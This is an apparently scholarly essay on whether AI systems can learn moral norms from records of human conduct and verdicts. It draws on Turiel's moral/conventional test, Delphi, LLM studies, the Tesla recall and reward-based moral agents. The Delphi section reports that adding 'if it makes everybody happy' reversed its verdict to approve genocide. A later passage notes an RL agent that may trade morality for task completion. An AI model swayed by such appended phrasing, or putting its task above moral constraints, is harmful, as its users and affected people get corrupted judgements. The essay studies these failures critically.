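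In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people choose which other participants would lose a one-dollar bonus. Four or five years earlier, the same people had said what they would do in imaginary trolley cases. Those who had said they would always minimise deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses, and those who would have let more people die by doing nothing were more likely to let more bonuses be lost. The link is unlikely to be an accident because it lasted for years, though the stakes were small and the trolley answers were again predictions of what people would do, not judgements of what was right.

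People's moral judgements are therefore a rough guide to their behaviour, and a machine that reproduced one would often fail to reproduce the other. The judgements may not always be the better model, though. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge situations they have never been in, or give answers that make them look good. If so, the students who faced the cages may have judged better than those who read about them.

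The later experiment also shows that a log of choices may reveal little about people's reasons. Participants faced the same decision twice, and about a third changed their choice the second time, mostly to spread the pain fairly. An observer who recorded only which buttons they pressed would miss that reason and think they had contradicted themselves.

### Cars that roll through stop signs

Tesla had to choose between what drivers do and what the law requires of them. In early 2022 it recalled the software in nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because it could drive through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. The software was a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for a system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises.

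Tesla filed a report on the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. According to the report, a car would roll through only if

- the driver had switched the function on;
- the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- it had a clear enough view;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

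Otherwise it stopped. The regulator was concerned that failing to stop could make a crash more likely. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function and disabled it with a software update.

Tesla's engineers designed the rolling stop as a feature and specified when the car could use it, so the cars had not learned it from human drivers. But many human drivers do the same thing, and a system trained to imitate ordinary driving might well learn it without anyone deciding that it should, and without those conditions.

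The descriptive norm at an empty junction is often to roll rather than stop. The injunctive norm is less clear, because the law forbids rolling and the police fine drivers for it, but many drivers see nothing wrong with it. Neither norm settles whether rolling is justified. In its favour, a full stop at an empty junction seems to protect nobody, and a driver behind who expects the car to roll may run into it. But a full stop protects people the driver has failed to notice. Tesla's conditions for rolling relied on the car having noticed everyone, so they gave no protection to anyone it had missed. That seems a good reason to require the stop even if most drivers roll.

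Regulators have since dealt with more obvious breaches. In October 2025 the same regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations with Full Self-Driving in use. Some cars had gone through red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such cases. Imitation probably does not explain these breaches, since most drivers stop for red lights and school buses, and a car that had copied the average driver might have done better.

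### From what people do to what a machine ought to do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object to copying people in principle. They call an approach mimetic if it derives what a machine ought to do from what people do or prefer, and anchored if it ties the machine to ethical concepts that don't come from observation. Applied to the stop sign, the mimetic argument would be:

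1. Most drivers roll through stop signs at empty junctions.
2. Therefore a car may roll through stop signs at empty junctions.

This is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume warned about. The missing premise would have to be something like "whatever most drivers do is permissible". That is itself an ethical claim, so observation can't show that it is true, and it looks false once stated. Kim and colleagues call trying to do without such a premise the naturalistic fallacy, and think anchored approaches are more likely to avoid it.

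*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) traces part of the confusion to the word "value", which can mean either what people regard as desirable or an ethical principle. Surveys can discover values only in the first sense. Recording people's moral judgements instead of their behaviour therefore still doesn't establish what is right, since "most people judge that this is wrong" doesn't entail "this is wrong". Letting machines develop norms through experience doesn't establish it either, because a norm can evolve without being valid.

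The 2019 paper proposes taking ethical principles from outside the data and using observation to supply the facts needed to apply them. A principle might forbid the robot to take something from a person who needs it and can't object. The robot would use its sensors and the hospital's records to find out whether this patient needs these tablets and whether she can object. It could not use the log to determine whether the principle is correct.

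The proposal has its own difficulty, because somebody has to choose the principles. Philosophers commonly test a principle by asking whether it gives acceptable answers in particular cases, and those answers are verdicts. A designer who rejected a principle because it let the robot take the tablets would be relying on the judgement that taking them is wrong, so human verdicts would shape the anchor too.

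A defender of the record can reply that the record is evidence of what is right, even though it doesn't make anything right. Similarly, if many doctors independently reach the same diagnosis, it is probably correct, though their diagnoses don't make the patient ill. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 0.6 probability of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if that probability is only 0.4, the majority will be wrong just as often.

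This reply avoids the fallacy by stating the missing premise that these people tend to be right about this sort of question. The premise is true of some records but not others. Drivers save time by rolling through stop signs, so their conduct is poor evidence that rolling is safe. Nurses gain nothing by condemning the theft of medication, and they know what happens to patients who miss a dose, so their verdict is good evidence. But the record alone can't show which judges are reliable, so someone has to decide that. Condorcet's result also fails if people copy one another, because a hundred people who repeat the first speaker provide no more evidence than she did alone.

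### Robots that comply with local norms

People often do follow one another, and this causes several of the problems that two philosophers have catalogued for robots that comply with social norms. They list seven troubles:

- **Norm biases:** the robot favours one group's way of doing things, as when a receptionist robot asks every visitor to uncover their face.
- **Paternalism:** a few people decide which norms are good for everyone else.
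- **Tyranny of the majority:** a vote on the robot's norms overrides minorities, or preserves a popular injustice.
- **Pluralistic ignorance:** people keep up a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each believes that the others support it.
- **Paths of least resistance:** people go on following a norm out of habit after they have rejected it.
- **Outdated norms:** the robot keeps to a norm that the community has dropped, or mistakes an ordinary breach for the start of a change.
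- **Robot-induced norm change:** people adapt to the robot and lose practices they valued.

Pluralistic ignorance can distort the record of verdicts as well as the record of conduct. In a study of American students, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many disliked heavy drinking but thought their fellow students approved of it. These students drank to avoid standing out, which gave others more evidence that drinking was popular.

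The hospital staff who waited at the lift only because they thought the others would resent pushing in were in the same position until the survey. If the robot had asked them in the staff room before the survey, they might have said that pushing in was selfish. A robot that then reminded newcomers to wait would have strengthened a norm that hardly anyone wanted.

With paths of least resistance, people's stated judgements are sincere, but they fail to act on them. The two philosophers describe a company whose employees agree that they should treat male and female managers alike, but who listen less carefully to the women and disparage them behind their backs. A robot that learned from the employees' conduct would learn to discount women's instructions. One that learned from their judgements would treat managers equally, though it might annoy people who didn't realise that they were doing otherwise.

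These two cases show that what people say isn't always a better guide than what they do. At the company, people's verdicts are better than their conduct, but at the lift, what people say in the staff room misleads as much as what they do, and only their private opinions would help. The two philosophers recommend improving such robots rather than giving up on them, by updating the norms over time, including marginalised groups in the design, and asking people whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect them to.

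### Delphi, a system trained on verdicts

The best-known attempt to train a machine on moral verdicts is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled 1.7 million examples of moral judgements from existing datasets, in which paid online workers had judged everyday situations. They used these examples to train a language model that had already been trained on common-sense questions. A user could type in an act and get back a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

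Delphi was good at changing its answer when a detail of the case called for it. It labelled killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save one's child as acceptable, and it labelled setting off a nuclear bomb to save one's child as wrong. People who checked its answers to examples outside its training data agreed with 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a larger language model without Delphi's training.

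Members of the public then tried Delphi and found that it gave prejudiced answers and that adding a pleasant phrase could reverse its verdict. It approved of genocide when the words "if it makes everybody happy" were added. The 92.1% score measured performance on examples much like the training data, and people who want to test a system's limits ask other kinds of questions.

Talat, Blix and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that Delphi's designers went from describing what crowd workers think to ruling on what is right, a step that Kim and colleagues reject. They also object to requiring a verdict on a sentence without its context. "Taking a patient's tablets" could describe a theft or the removal of a contaminated batch, and a person would ask which before answering. Finally, they stress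 accountability. Someone who condemns a neighbour's conduct can be asked to defend the judgement, but it is unclear who answers for a verdict that a model has derived from the judgements of thousands of anonymous workers.

Delphi's creators had warned that it was a research prototype and shouldn't give people moral advice. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), a later account by Jiang and colleagues, describes it as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States. This answers much of the first objection, because predicting people's judgements doesn't imply that those judgements are right. It also means that the 92.1% can't show how often Delphi's verdicts are right or how well they match judgements in other countries. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi has little awareness of other cultures and is prone to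 bias, and they explore hybrid systems that combine learned verdicts with explicit moral principles.

Some of the same researchers have also moved away from single verdicts. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaleido that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an act and estimates whether each supports or opposes it. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, it might list honesty as opposing the lie and kindness as supporting it. A user could then disagree with a particular consideration, which is hard to do with "it's wrong". But people still have to weigh the considerations, and a list based on human judgements can leave out whatever people overlook.

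### Models that separate what is right from what people do

Users can ask a general-purpose language model what people would do as well as what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered both kinds of question. None of the six is among today's leading models.

In each scenario, someone witnesses an offence and knows who committed it. The researchers varied the offence (assault, fraud or burglary), its seriousness (four levels) and the offender's relationship to the witness (from stranger to family member). They asked the model one of three questions: whether it is right to report the offence, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would. Variations in wording brought the total to 1,296 prompts.

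On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting the offender was right. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the offender was a close friend or relative of the witness. When asked what they would do themselves, they chose to report more than 90% of the time. In one example, a witness sees a best friend break into a house. o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend because burglary harms people and friendship shouldn't outweigh that, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

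These models had therefore learned something about both kinds of norm, and their stated decisions followed their verdicts rather than their predictions of what people would do. The researchers suspect that training after the initial text-prediction stage pushes models towards idealised answers. They also tested four versions of OLMo, a family of open models, which behaved less uniformly. Two judged reporting right in roughly 80% of cases, predicted that people would report in about 12% and chose to report in 53% to 61%. Another predicted reporting more often (75%) than it judged reporting right (58%).

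The study can't show whether the predictions were accurate. Four people labelled 80 of the scenarios as a check, but they marked whether someone *should* report the offence, so their labels test verdicts rather than predictions about conduct. The paper also describes its procedure inconsistently, reporting three runs of each prompt in one place and a single run in another.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats the gap between the models' predictions of human behaviour and their own decisions as a possible defect, because advice that ignores how people behave may seem rigid or insensitive. That is a reasonable worry about tone, but protecting a friend isn't right just because many people would do it. A better argument, also in the paper, is that loyalty to family and friends may be a moral duty, and that some ethical traditions give it more weight than these models did. If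 so, the models' verdicts are wrong, and copying their predictions would correct them only by luck.

The word "decision" also calls for caution. Much like the students who read about the mice, the models answered yes or no to a question about what they would do, with no real friend to report.

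## Moral norms and merely social norms

Most people think that a hospital can change its rule about lifts but can't make it right to take a confused patient's tablets. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel based a test on this difference that children as young as four can take.

### Turiel's test

Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, believed that children under about six have a single idea of wrongness, roughly that wrong acts are those that get punished. Such a child would resemble a robot that learned norms from sanctions alone. Turiel thought young children already had two ideas of wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* says he built his test from two features that some philosophers ascribe to moral judgements: they hold for everyone in similar circumstances, and no authority can cancel them.

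An experimenter tells a child a short story about somebody breaking a rule, for example by hitting another child or by wearing pyjamas to school, and then asks:

1. Was it wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
4. Why is it wrong?

Children typically answered that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened, because it hurts. They typically thought wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it or at a school with different rules, and they explained what was wrong with it by mentioning rules, teachers and what people expect. Most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday. Later studies found the same pattern in adults, in several countries and religions, and in autistic children.

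In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) studied what happens when three- to five-year-olds break rules. The study took in ten preschools, and the first results covered 98 breaches at four of them. In the fuller version, published in 1978, both children and adults reacted to moral breaches such as hitting, while almost only adults reacted to breaches of convention. A robot that logged reactions might therefore learn to sort the two kinds of breach by who objects. That would work less well on a ward, where a patient deprived of her tablets may be too confused to object.

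*Social Domain Theory*, an introduction to Turiel's approach, attributes the children's answers to the effects of the acts. A child can see that hitting hurts, whether or not a school has a rule against it. Wearing pyjamas causes trouble only where people expect other clothes.

The test has a limit that matters for machines. "Moral" can mean the opposite of "immoral" or of "non-moral", and the test concerns only the second sense. It can show that a child treats hitting as a moral matter rather than a matter of school rules, but not that the child is right. Someone who thought writing with the left hand was wrong everywhere, whatever anyone said, would also give the moral pattern of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that psychologists in Turiel's tradition sometimes overlook this.

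### What a judgement rests on

Turiel's questions distinguish moral from conventional judgements by form (does the judgement apply everywhere?) and by content (is it about harm, justice or rights?). In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), Nicholas Southwood argues that neither separates the two, and that they differ in their grounds. W. A. Edmundson explains in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, that on Southwood's view a moral judgement is practice-independent, because the person who makes it would not justify it by what people around them do or accept. A conventional judgement is practice-dependent, because its justification must include some such practice, though it may include other things too.

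Suppose two nurses both say that it is wrong to take a patient's tablets. One would defend this by saying that the patient needs them and can't object. The other would say only that it is against hospital policy. The verdicts have the same content, but on Southwood's view only the first nurse's can be a moral judgement. A robot trained on the verdicts alone could not tell them apart, and the difference would show only if the policy changed.

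Practices can still matter to a moral judgement indirectly. Endangering other drivers is wrong, so in Britain it is wrong to drive on the right. The British practice determines which side is dangerous, but it isn't why endangering people is wrong. In Southwood's terms, the practice only activates the conditions under which a moral principle applies. The lift rule may work the same way. Once people rely on a queue, someone who pushes in treats the woman with the walking frame as if her time didn't count, and she could have a moral complaint. So most real rules have a moral and a conventional part, and even a robot with faultless moral principles would need the record of human behaviour to find out what people are relying on.

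Southwood told Edmundson that outsiders can't make the conventional judgements that constitute a group's norms, because making one involves accepting the practice as that of one's own group. On this account, a robot that told a visitor "we queue here" would be making such a judgement only if it belonged to the group. But it could still describe the rule correctly as an outsider, just as an anthropologist can understand shell money. A robot at a lift may only need to describe the rule.

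### The argument from practice-dependence

The distinction suggests an argument about what a machine can learn from behaviour:

1. What a social norm requires depends on what a community does, expects and sanctions.
2. So a full enough record of what the community does, expects and sanctions can settle what the norm requires.
3. What a moral norm requires does not depend on any of that.
4. So even a full record is only fallible evidence of what a moral norm requires.
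5. So a machine confined to the record may master social norms and still lack moral ones.

The argument supports following the record of human behaviour when a robot uses a lift. If the staff start letting trolleys on first, a robot that follows the record will rightly do the same.

Suppose all the staff on Ward 6 take tablets from confused patients. They swap the tablets in the break room, expect newcomers to join in, and tease a nurse who leaves a full cup on a tray. A robot that learned only from Ward 6 would have plenty of consistent data and learn to do the same. Its designers could add records from other wards, where the staff condemn the practice. That would probably correct the robot, but only because the other staff judge better. If staff in every hospital in the country behaved like those on Ward 6, adding their records would not correct it.

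The conclusion is qualified with "may" because a machine that learned from people with good judgement could get every moral question right. The argument is only that copying the record faithfully does not guarantee this.

### Beliefs that conduct only indicates

A record of conduct alone does not settle what the social norms are. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm consists partly of people's expectations of one another, and Southwood likewise describes conventional norms as made up of attitudes. Conduct is evidence of these attitudes, but it can mislead, as it did when the staff kept up a queue that few of them cared about.

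Robots would also have to know who can change a rule. In *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, Nobes and Pawson asked 129 children aged four to nine about rules that adults or children had invented and then tried to change. The children thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children, and they were less willing to let children make the changes. Likewise, a notice that trolleys go first changes the lift rule if the facilities manager signs it, but not if a visitor does.

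A defender of the argument can add expectations and authority to the record by asking people about them. The record is then fallible evidence about social norms too, since people may conceal or misjudge what they think. But errors about social norms and errors about moral norms need different corrections. If the robot has misread the lift rule, a more accurate survey of the staff will correct the mistake. On Ward 6, even a perfectly accurate survey would confirm that everyone accepts taking the tablets, so it would not correct the moral error.

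### Tying morality to practice

Many philosophers would reject the claim that moral norms are independent of practice. Relativists hold that acts are right or wrong only relative to a community's morality. If relativists are right, a complete record of the community's morality settles moral questions, and the robot on Ward 6 may have made no mistake.

LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, an online edition of a book by the philosopher David Velleman, describes a difficulty for this view. Relativists deny that there is a universal morality, but to avoid nihilism they must also show that local moralities bind people. An anthropologist can report that a practice is permissible in one community and not in another without implying that anyone has a reason to do anything. If she adds that people conform out of solidarity or fear of punishment, she has only reported more facts about them.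 Similarly, a robot could list what Ward 6 permits, but a relativist would still have to explain why these local customs give anyone a reason to take the tablets.

Relativists also have to say which community's standards count. The nurses on Ward 6 belong to the ward, the hospital, a profession and a country, whose standards conflict. The patient also belongs to the ward, and she has never accepted the practice. A relativist might answer that the nurses' profession forbids the theft and that its standards bind them. That answer correctly condemns the theft, but a log of the ward wouldn't show which standards have priority.

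Constructivists tie morality to what people would accept under better conditions than actual ones. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The patient could reasonably reject a principle that let staff take medicine she needs whenever she became too confused to object. On this view, morality depends on people but not on what they actually do. To apply the test, a robot would have to work out what each person stands to lose and whether her objection is reasonable, which means reasoning from a norm rather than reading the record of behaviour. Constructivism therefore threatens the argument much less than relativism does.

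### Harms that an authority seems to permit

Other critics deny that people draw the distinction as neatly as Turiel's results suggest. Most early experiments used examples of children's behaviour in a playground. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked 1,635 adults online about more serious harms. Each participant read one scenario, said whether the act was OK, then answered again after a change in the time, the place or what an authority had said. In one scenario, an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. Many more participants accepted this when the scenario was set 300 years ago than when it was set in 2004.

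The scenarios about authority produced these results:

| Act | Called it OK when an authority allowed it | Called it OK when an authority forbade it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

If rules against harm were always independent of authority, the two columns would be about equal. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people treat some of these rules as dependent on authority, and doubt that the test identifies a real psychological division. The difference was smaller for slavery in the scenarios about distance, where 11% accepted it in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South.

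*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* replies that the sailor, the pupil and the prisoner were harmed as punishment for something they had done wrong. People may think that authorities can decide whom to punish and how, without thinking that those authorities can permit harm to the innocent. The reply is plausible for those three cases, but it doesn't obviously apply to the hitting and hair-pulling stories, and the commandos were training, not being punished.

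The wording allows another explanation. A teacher who spanks a pupil against the law and her principal's orders both hurts a child and disobeys, so someone who saw nothing wrong with spanking could still object to the disobedience. The 44% who accepted spanking when the principal allowed it may never have thought of it as a moral wrong, in which case their answers don't show that moral wrongs depend on authority. The order of the questions also affected the answers in most of the scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear what that means. The dispute has continued, for instance in *On the Morality of Harm*, where Stich, Fessler and Kelly reply to critics of the 2007 study.

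Even if the critics are right, a robot that learned from these participants might conclude that a superior's permission often makes it acceptable to hurt someone. A doctor's order can make it acceptable for a nurse to withhold a painkiller, but that is because the order normally reflects what is good for the patient. The manager's permission on Ward 6 has no such basis.

### Moral norms outside the playground

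Moral norms are as hard to distinguish from social norms by their content as by their authority. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and colleagues compared orthodox Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans in Chicago. The Indian participants considered it a serious moral wrong for a man to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

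Turiel and colleagues answered that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would deny his father's soul salvation. Both groups could share the principle that one shouldn't harm others, with the Indian participants applying it to a harm that the Americans didn't believe in. If so, the rule's moral force depends on whether the belief is true, though everyone in the community follows the rule either way. A robot that logged the sons' meals would learn that they avoid chicken, but not that they do so to protect their fathers.

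This reply doesn't cover every case. Two more recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked people directly whether anyone was harmed by acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers about many of the acts they called harmless. Turiel's own team had found something similar when a substantial number of American students condemned incest wherever it happened and whatever the law said, often without mentioning harm, justice or rights. Southwood's proposal fits these cases better, because someone can think a flag sacred without thinking that local practice makes it so. But he doesn't say what is sufficient for a judgement to be moral, so he leaves open whether these judgements are moral.

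Moral norms may simply be conventions that people enforce with special severity. Many elements of the theory of appropriateness fit this view, since Leibo and colleagues hold that the content of norms is largely arbitrary and that sanctions maintain them. The view also has some experimental support. In a study that Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker presented in 2002, children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional breaches when both seemed equally serious. However, this was a conference paper, and the result would need replication before it could carry much weight.

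The philosopher Joseph Heath thinks many of his colleagues seized on Turiel's work because they feared treating moral rules as social norms would lead to relativism. He may be right about their motives, but the severity view doesn't easily account for mild moral wrongs and serious conventional ones. A nurse who tells a patient a small, unkind lie may get only a disapproving look, while a surgeon who comes to a formal hearing in swimming trunks may damage his career. Yet most people would say that a committee could make the trunks acceptable by permitting them, but that the lie would be unkind whatever the committee decided.

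A defender could answer that this is part of the convention too, because the community enforces some rules on the understanding that nobody may cancel them. This is a good answer, and the strongest one in favour of the record. If people think no local authority can cancel the medicine rule, they say so, and a machine can learn that from their verdicts. A robot that had learned from people in general that taking the tablets would be wrong "even if the whole ward did it" could refuse on Ward 6, following the wider practice instead of the ward's. The argument from practice-dependence then applies only to mistakes that the wider community shares, which are rarer than a single ward's but have been much worse, such as the acceptance of slavery in the ancient world.

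### What moral words refer to

Whether a machine could detect a moral mistake that most people share depends partly on what "wrong" means. If it just meant "what most of us condemn", the majority could never be mistaken about what is wrong.

Richard Boyd offered an alternative in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). People used "water" successfully for thousands of years before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen. On a causal theory of reference, the word referred to H₂O all along, because H₂O regulated how people used it. Boyd proposed that moral words work similarly. On his account, "good" refers to whatever property regulates its use so that what people say about goodness tends to become more accurate over time. He thought this property was a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, together with whatever makes those things support one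 another.

On this theory, everyone on Ward 6 could say that taking the tablets was right and be mistaken by the standard of their own words, as people were when they called whales fish. A language model trained on human usage might also inherit the reference of "wrong" from the people who wrote its training text, if its use of the word is causally connected to theirs in the right way. It could then in principle discover that most of those people were mistaken, but it would have to treat their usage as evidence of what the word refers to, much as a chemist treats the things people call water. Training it to predict their verdicts would work against this, because it would score best by repeating their mistakes.

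Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment they called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose the property that regulates people's use of "right" on Earth concerns the consequences of acts. On a distant, similar planet, people also use "right" to decide what to do and to assess one another, but the property that regulates their usage concerns duties. On Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties, so when a traveller from Earth calls an act right and her host denies it, they aren't disagreeing, any more than two people disagree when one talks about river banks and the other about savings banks. Yet it seems obvious that they are disagreeing about what to do.

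The same objection applies to two hospitals, one where usage of "right" follows what does the most good for patients overall, and another where it follows what each patient is entitled to. Designers train one robot on each hospital's usage. A patient urgently needs a drug that is on the tray of another patient, who is confused but could manage without it until morning. The first robot says that taking the drug is right, and the second says that it isn't. If Boyd is correct and these properties do regulate the two usages, each robot may be speaking truly in its own hospital's language, but that wouldn't help a nurse decide whether to take the drug.

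Boyd's defenders can reply that human needs are much the same everywhere, so usage in the two places would not have such different causes. They can also say that the travellers disagree about what to do, even though their words refer to different things. But if Horgan and Timmons are correct, "right" is a moral word largely because of its role in deciding what to do and justifying it, and a machine that only predicted where people apply the word would miss that role. More data on usage also would not show which hospital had the better standard.

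### People who may know norms only as rules

Psychopathy seemed a natural test of whether someone could master social norms but lack moral ones. Psychopaths generally reason normally and know their society's rules, but often break them without guilt. The philosopher Shaun Nichols gave a reason to expect them to fail Turiel's test. He argued that people treat a rule as independent of authority when they have strong feelings about breaches of it. In one of his experiments, participants judged that a dinner guest shouldn't spit in his glass before drinking from it, even if the hosts had said that anyone could. Nichols attributed this judgement to disgust rather than concern about harm.

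If Nichols were right, a machine without feelings would need some other way to distinguish the two kinds of norm. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked participants whether anyone was negatively affected. The 71% who thought the other guests were affected were more likely to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. In later work, Royzman et al. (2011) describe the wrongness of acts such as stealing as "socially transcendent", meaning people see it as largely independent of social rules. A belief that someone gets hurt may therefore explain most of what Nichols attributed to feelings, and a machine could have something like that belief without feeling disgust.

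In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic prisoners with ten other prisoners, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The others distinguished moral from conventional breaches much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths responded to both in the same way. Some philosophers inferred that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements. Neil Levy wrote that for psychopaths all offences are merely conventional, so hurting someone is no worse to them than double-parking.

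Blair's data fit that reading badly. The psychopaths said that both hitting and breaches of convention would still be wrong if an authority allowed them. Blair suggested that these prisoners may have wanted to seem reformed, which would give them good reason to call everything wrong.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) therefore used a forced-choice version of the test, which makes such strategic answers harder. They gave it to 109 prisoners and measured how psychopathic each one was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did on the test, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

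The larger study deserves more weight than Blair's, which compared ten people with ten others. Psychopathy therefore gives little support to the idea that a person can learn social norms without recognising moral ones. But if psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones and still do serious harm, a robot could also pass Turiel's test and still take the tablets.

### Putting the questions to a language model

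If a language model answers Turiel's four questions correctly for hitting and pyjamas, that is little evidence that it can separate moral norms from merely social ones in other cases. Many textbooks and articles give both examples with the expected answers, so the model could be repeating them.

In the study of reporting offenders, most models distinguished their verdicts from their predictions of what people would do, which is part of the distinction between moral and merely social norms. To pass Turiel's test, a model must also keep its verdict when the community permits the act or an authority orders it, and drop the verdict if the rule is only a convention. A model that always answered "still wrong" would fail to separate conventions from moral rules, as Blair's prisoners did.

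A fair test would use unfamiliar, equally serious breaches, so that a model couldn't succeed by labelling the worse-sounding one a moral breach. It might describe one ward where staff wear green badges on Tuesdays and another where they read patients' private letters aloud, and vary who has approved each practice. It would also have to include cases in which permission properly changes a moral verdict, such as a patient who says she would like her letters read out. The researchers would also need to check whether an agent that said reading the letters was wrong would refuse to read them if the ward manager ordered it to.

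### A separate reward for morality

Engineers who train agents with rewards often treat morality as one more goal. They subtract a penalty for harm from the points the agent earns for its task, then call the resulting behaviour moral. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* when that label is justified. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common.

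They start from an agent with a single reward function, which they interpret as its self-interest. An action in a given situation is good for the agent if its reward is positive, and the agent ought to take it if it belongs to the policy with the highest total reward. Because morality is a different standard from self-interest and can conflict with it, they argue that the natural way to represent it is with a separate moral reward function. An action is morally right if it belongs to the policy that maximises the moral reward. Without such a function, there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral or immoral.

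Knoks and Slavkovik apply this criterion to three existing systems. In one, Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play the video game Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent learned a set of rewards from demonstrations in which players left the ghosts alone, and another component switched between a policy based on these rewards and one that maximised points. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned rewards mix the players' interest in points with the intended moral penalty. A robot has the same difficulty when it watches a porter wait at a lift and can't tell whether the porter is following a norm or wants to rest.

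Abel and colleagues, by contrast, gave their agent a "true ethical utility function" that it had to discover. In their example, the agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong act earns nothing. If both possibilities are equally likely, the agent earns an average of 0.5 points by baking at once, 1.5 by killing at once, and 2 by first asking a companion which act is ethical and then doing it, so it learns to ask. The system meets the criterion because it has a moral reward function, but that function implies that killing three people is morally right in one of the two situations.

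The criterion determines which part of a system moral words apply to, but not whether that part is correct. If engineers learned a reward function from the reactions of the staff on Ward 6 and labelled it "moral", taking the tablets would count as the moral policy.

Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a single reward combines different reasons into one number. A person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child has a reason to keep the promise and a stronger one to save the child. The promise still counts for something, which is why she owes the friend an apology. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a separate reward function for each value and rank the functions so that the agent serves the highest first. This keeps the reasons distinct, but the ranking never changes, whereas a promise can matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another.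 Their system also counts the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and sometimes ranks it above others, so the agent may act less morally to complete its task.

The hospital robot would also need to keep social norms separate from moral ones, which goes beyond what Knoks and Slavkovik propose. Its designers could let it learn one reward function from each ward's conduct, expectations and sanctions, and update it whenever the ward changes. A second function, for moral norms, would not change merely because a ward did. The robot would then let trolleys on first where that had become the rule, and still leave the tablets alone on Ward 6. The designers would sometimes have to correct the second function too, when someone gave them a good reason to think it mistaken, but a ward's ceasing to follow its norms would not be such a reason.

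## Right conduct without right reasons

Suppose the engineers got the hospital robot to do the right thing in every situation. It would wait at the lift, remove the contaminated batch and leave the tablets on Ward 6 alone. Someone could still ask whether anything moral was missing.

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. The shopkeeper does this because honesty is good for business. Kant held that his conduct agrees with duty but has no moral worth, meaning it earns him no moral credit, because duty isn't why he does it.

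Kant also denied moral worth to helping others simply because one enjoys it. Many philosophers now find this too strict, and say that an act has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Nomy Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit despite this mistaken belief, because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right.

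Alison Hills asks for more than this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor has begun to wonder about eating meat. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says that she doesn't understand why. Someone with moral understanding can

- follow another person's explanation of why an act is right or wrong;
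- explain it in her own words;
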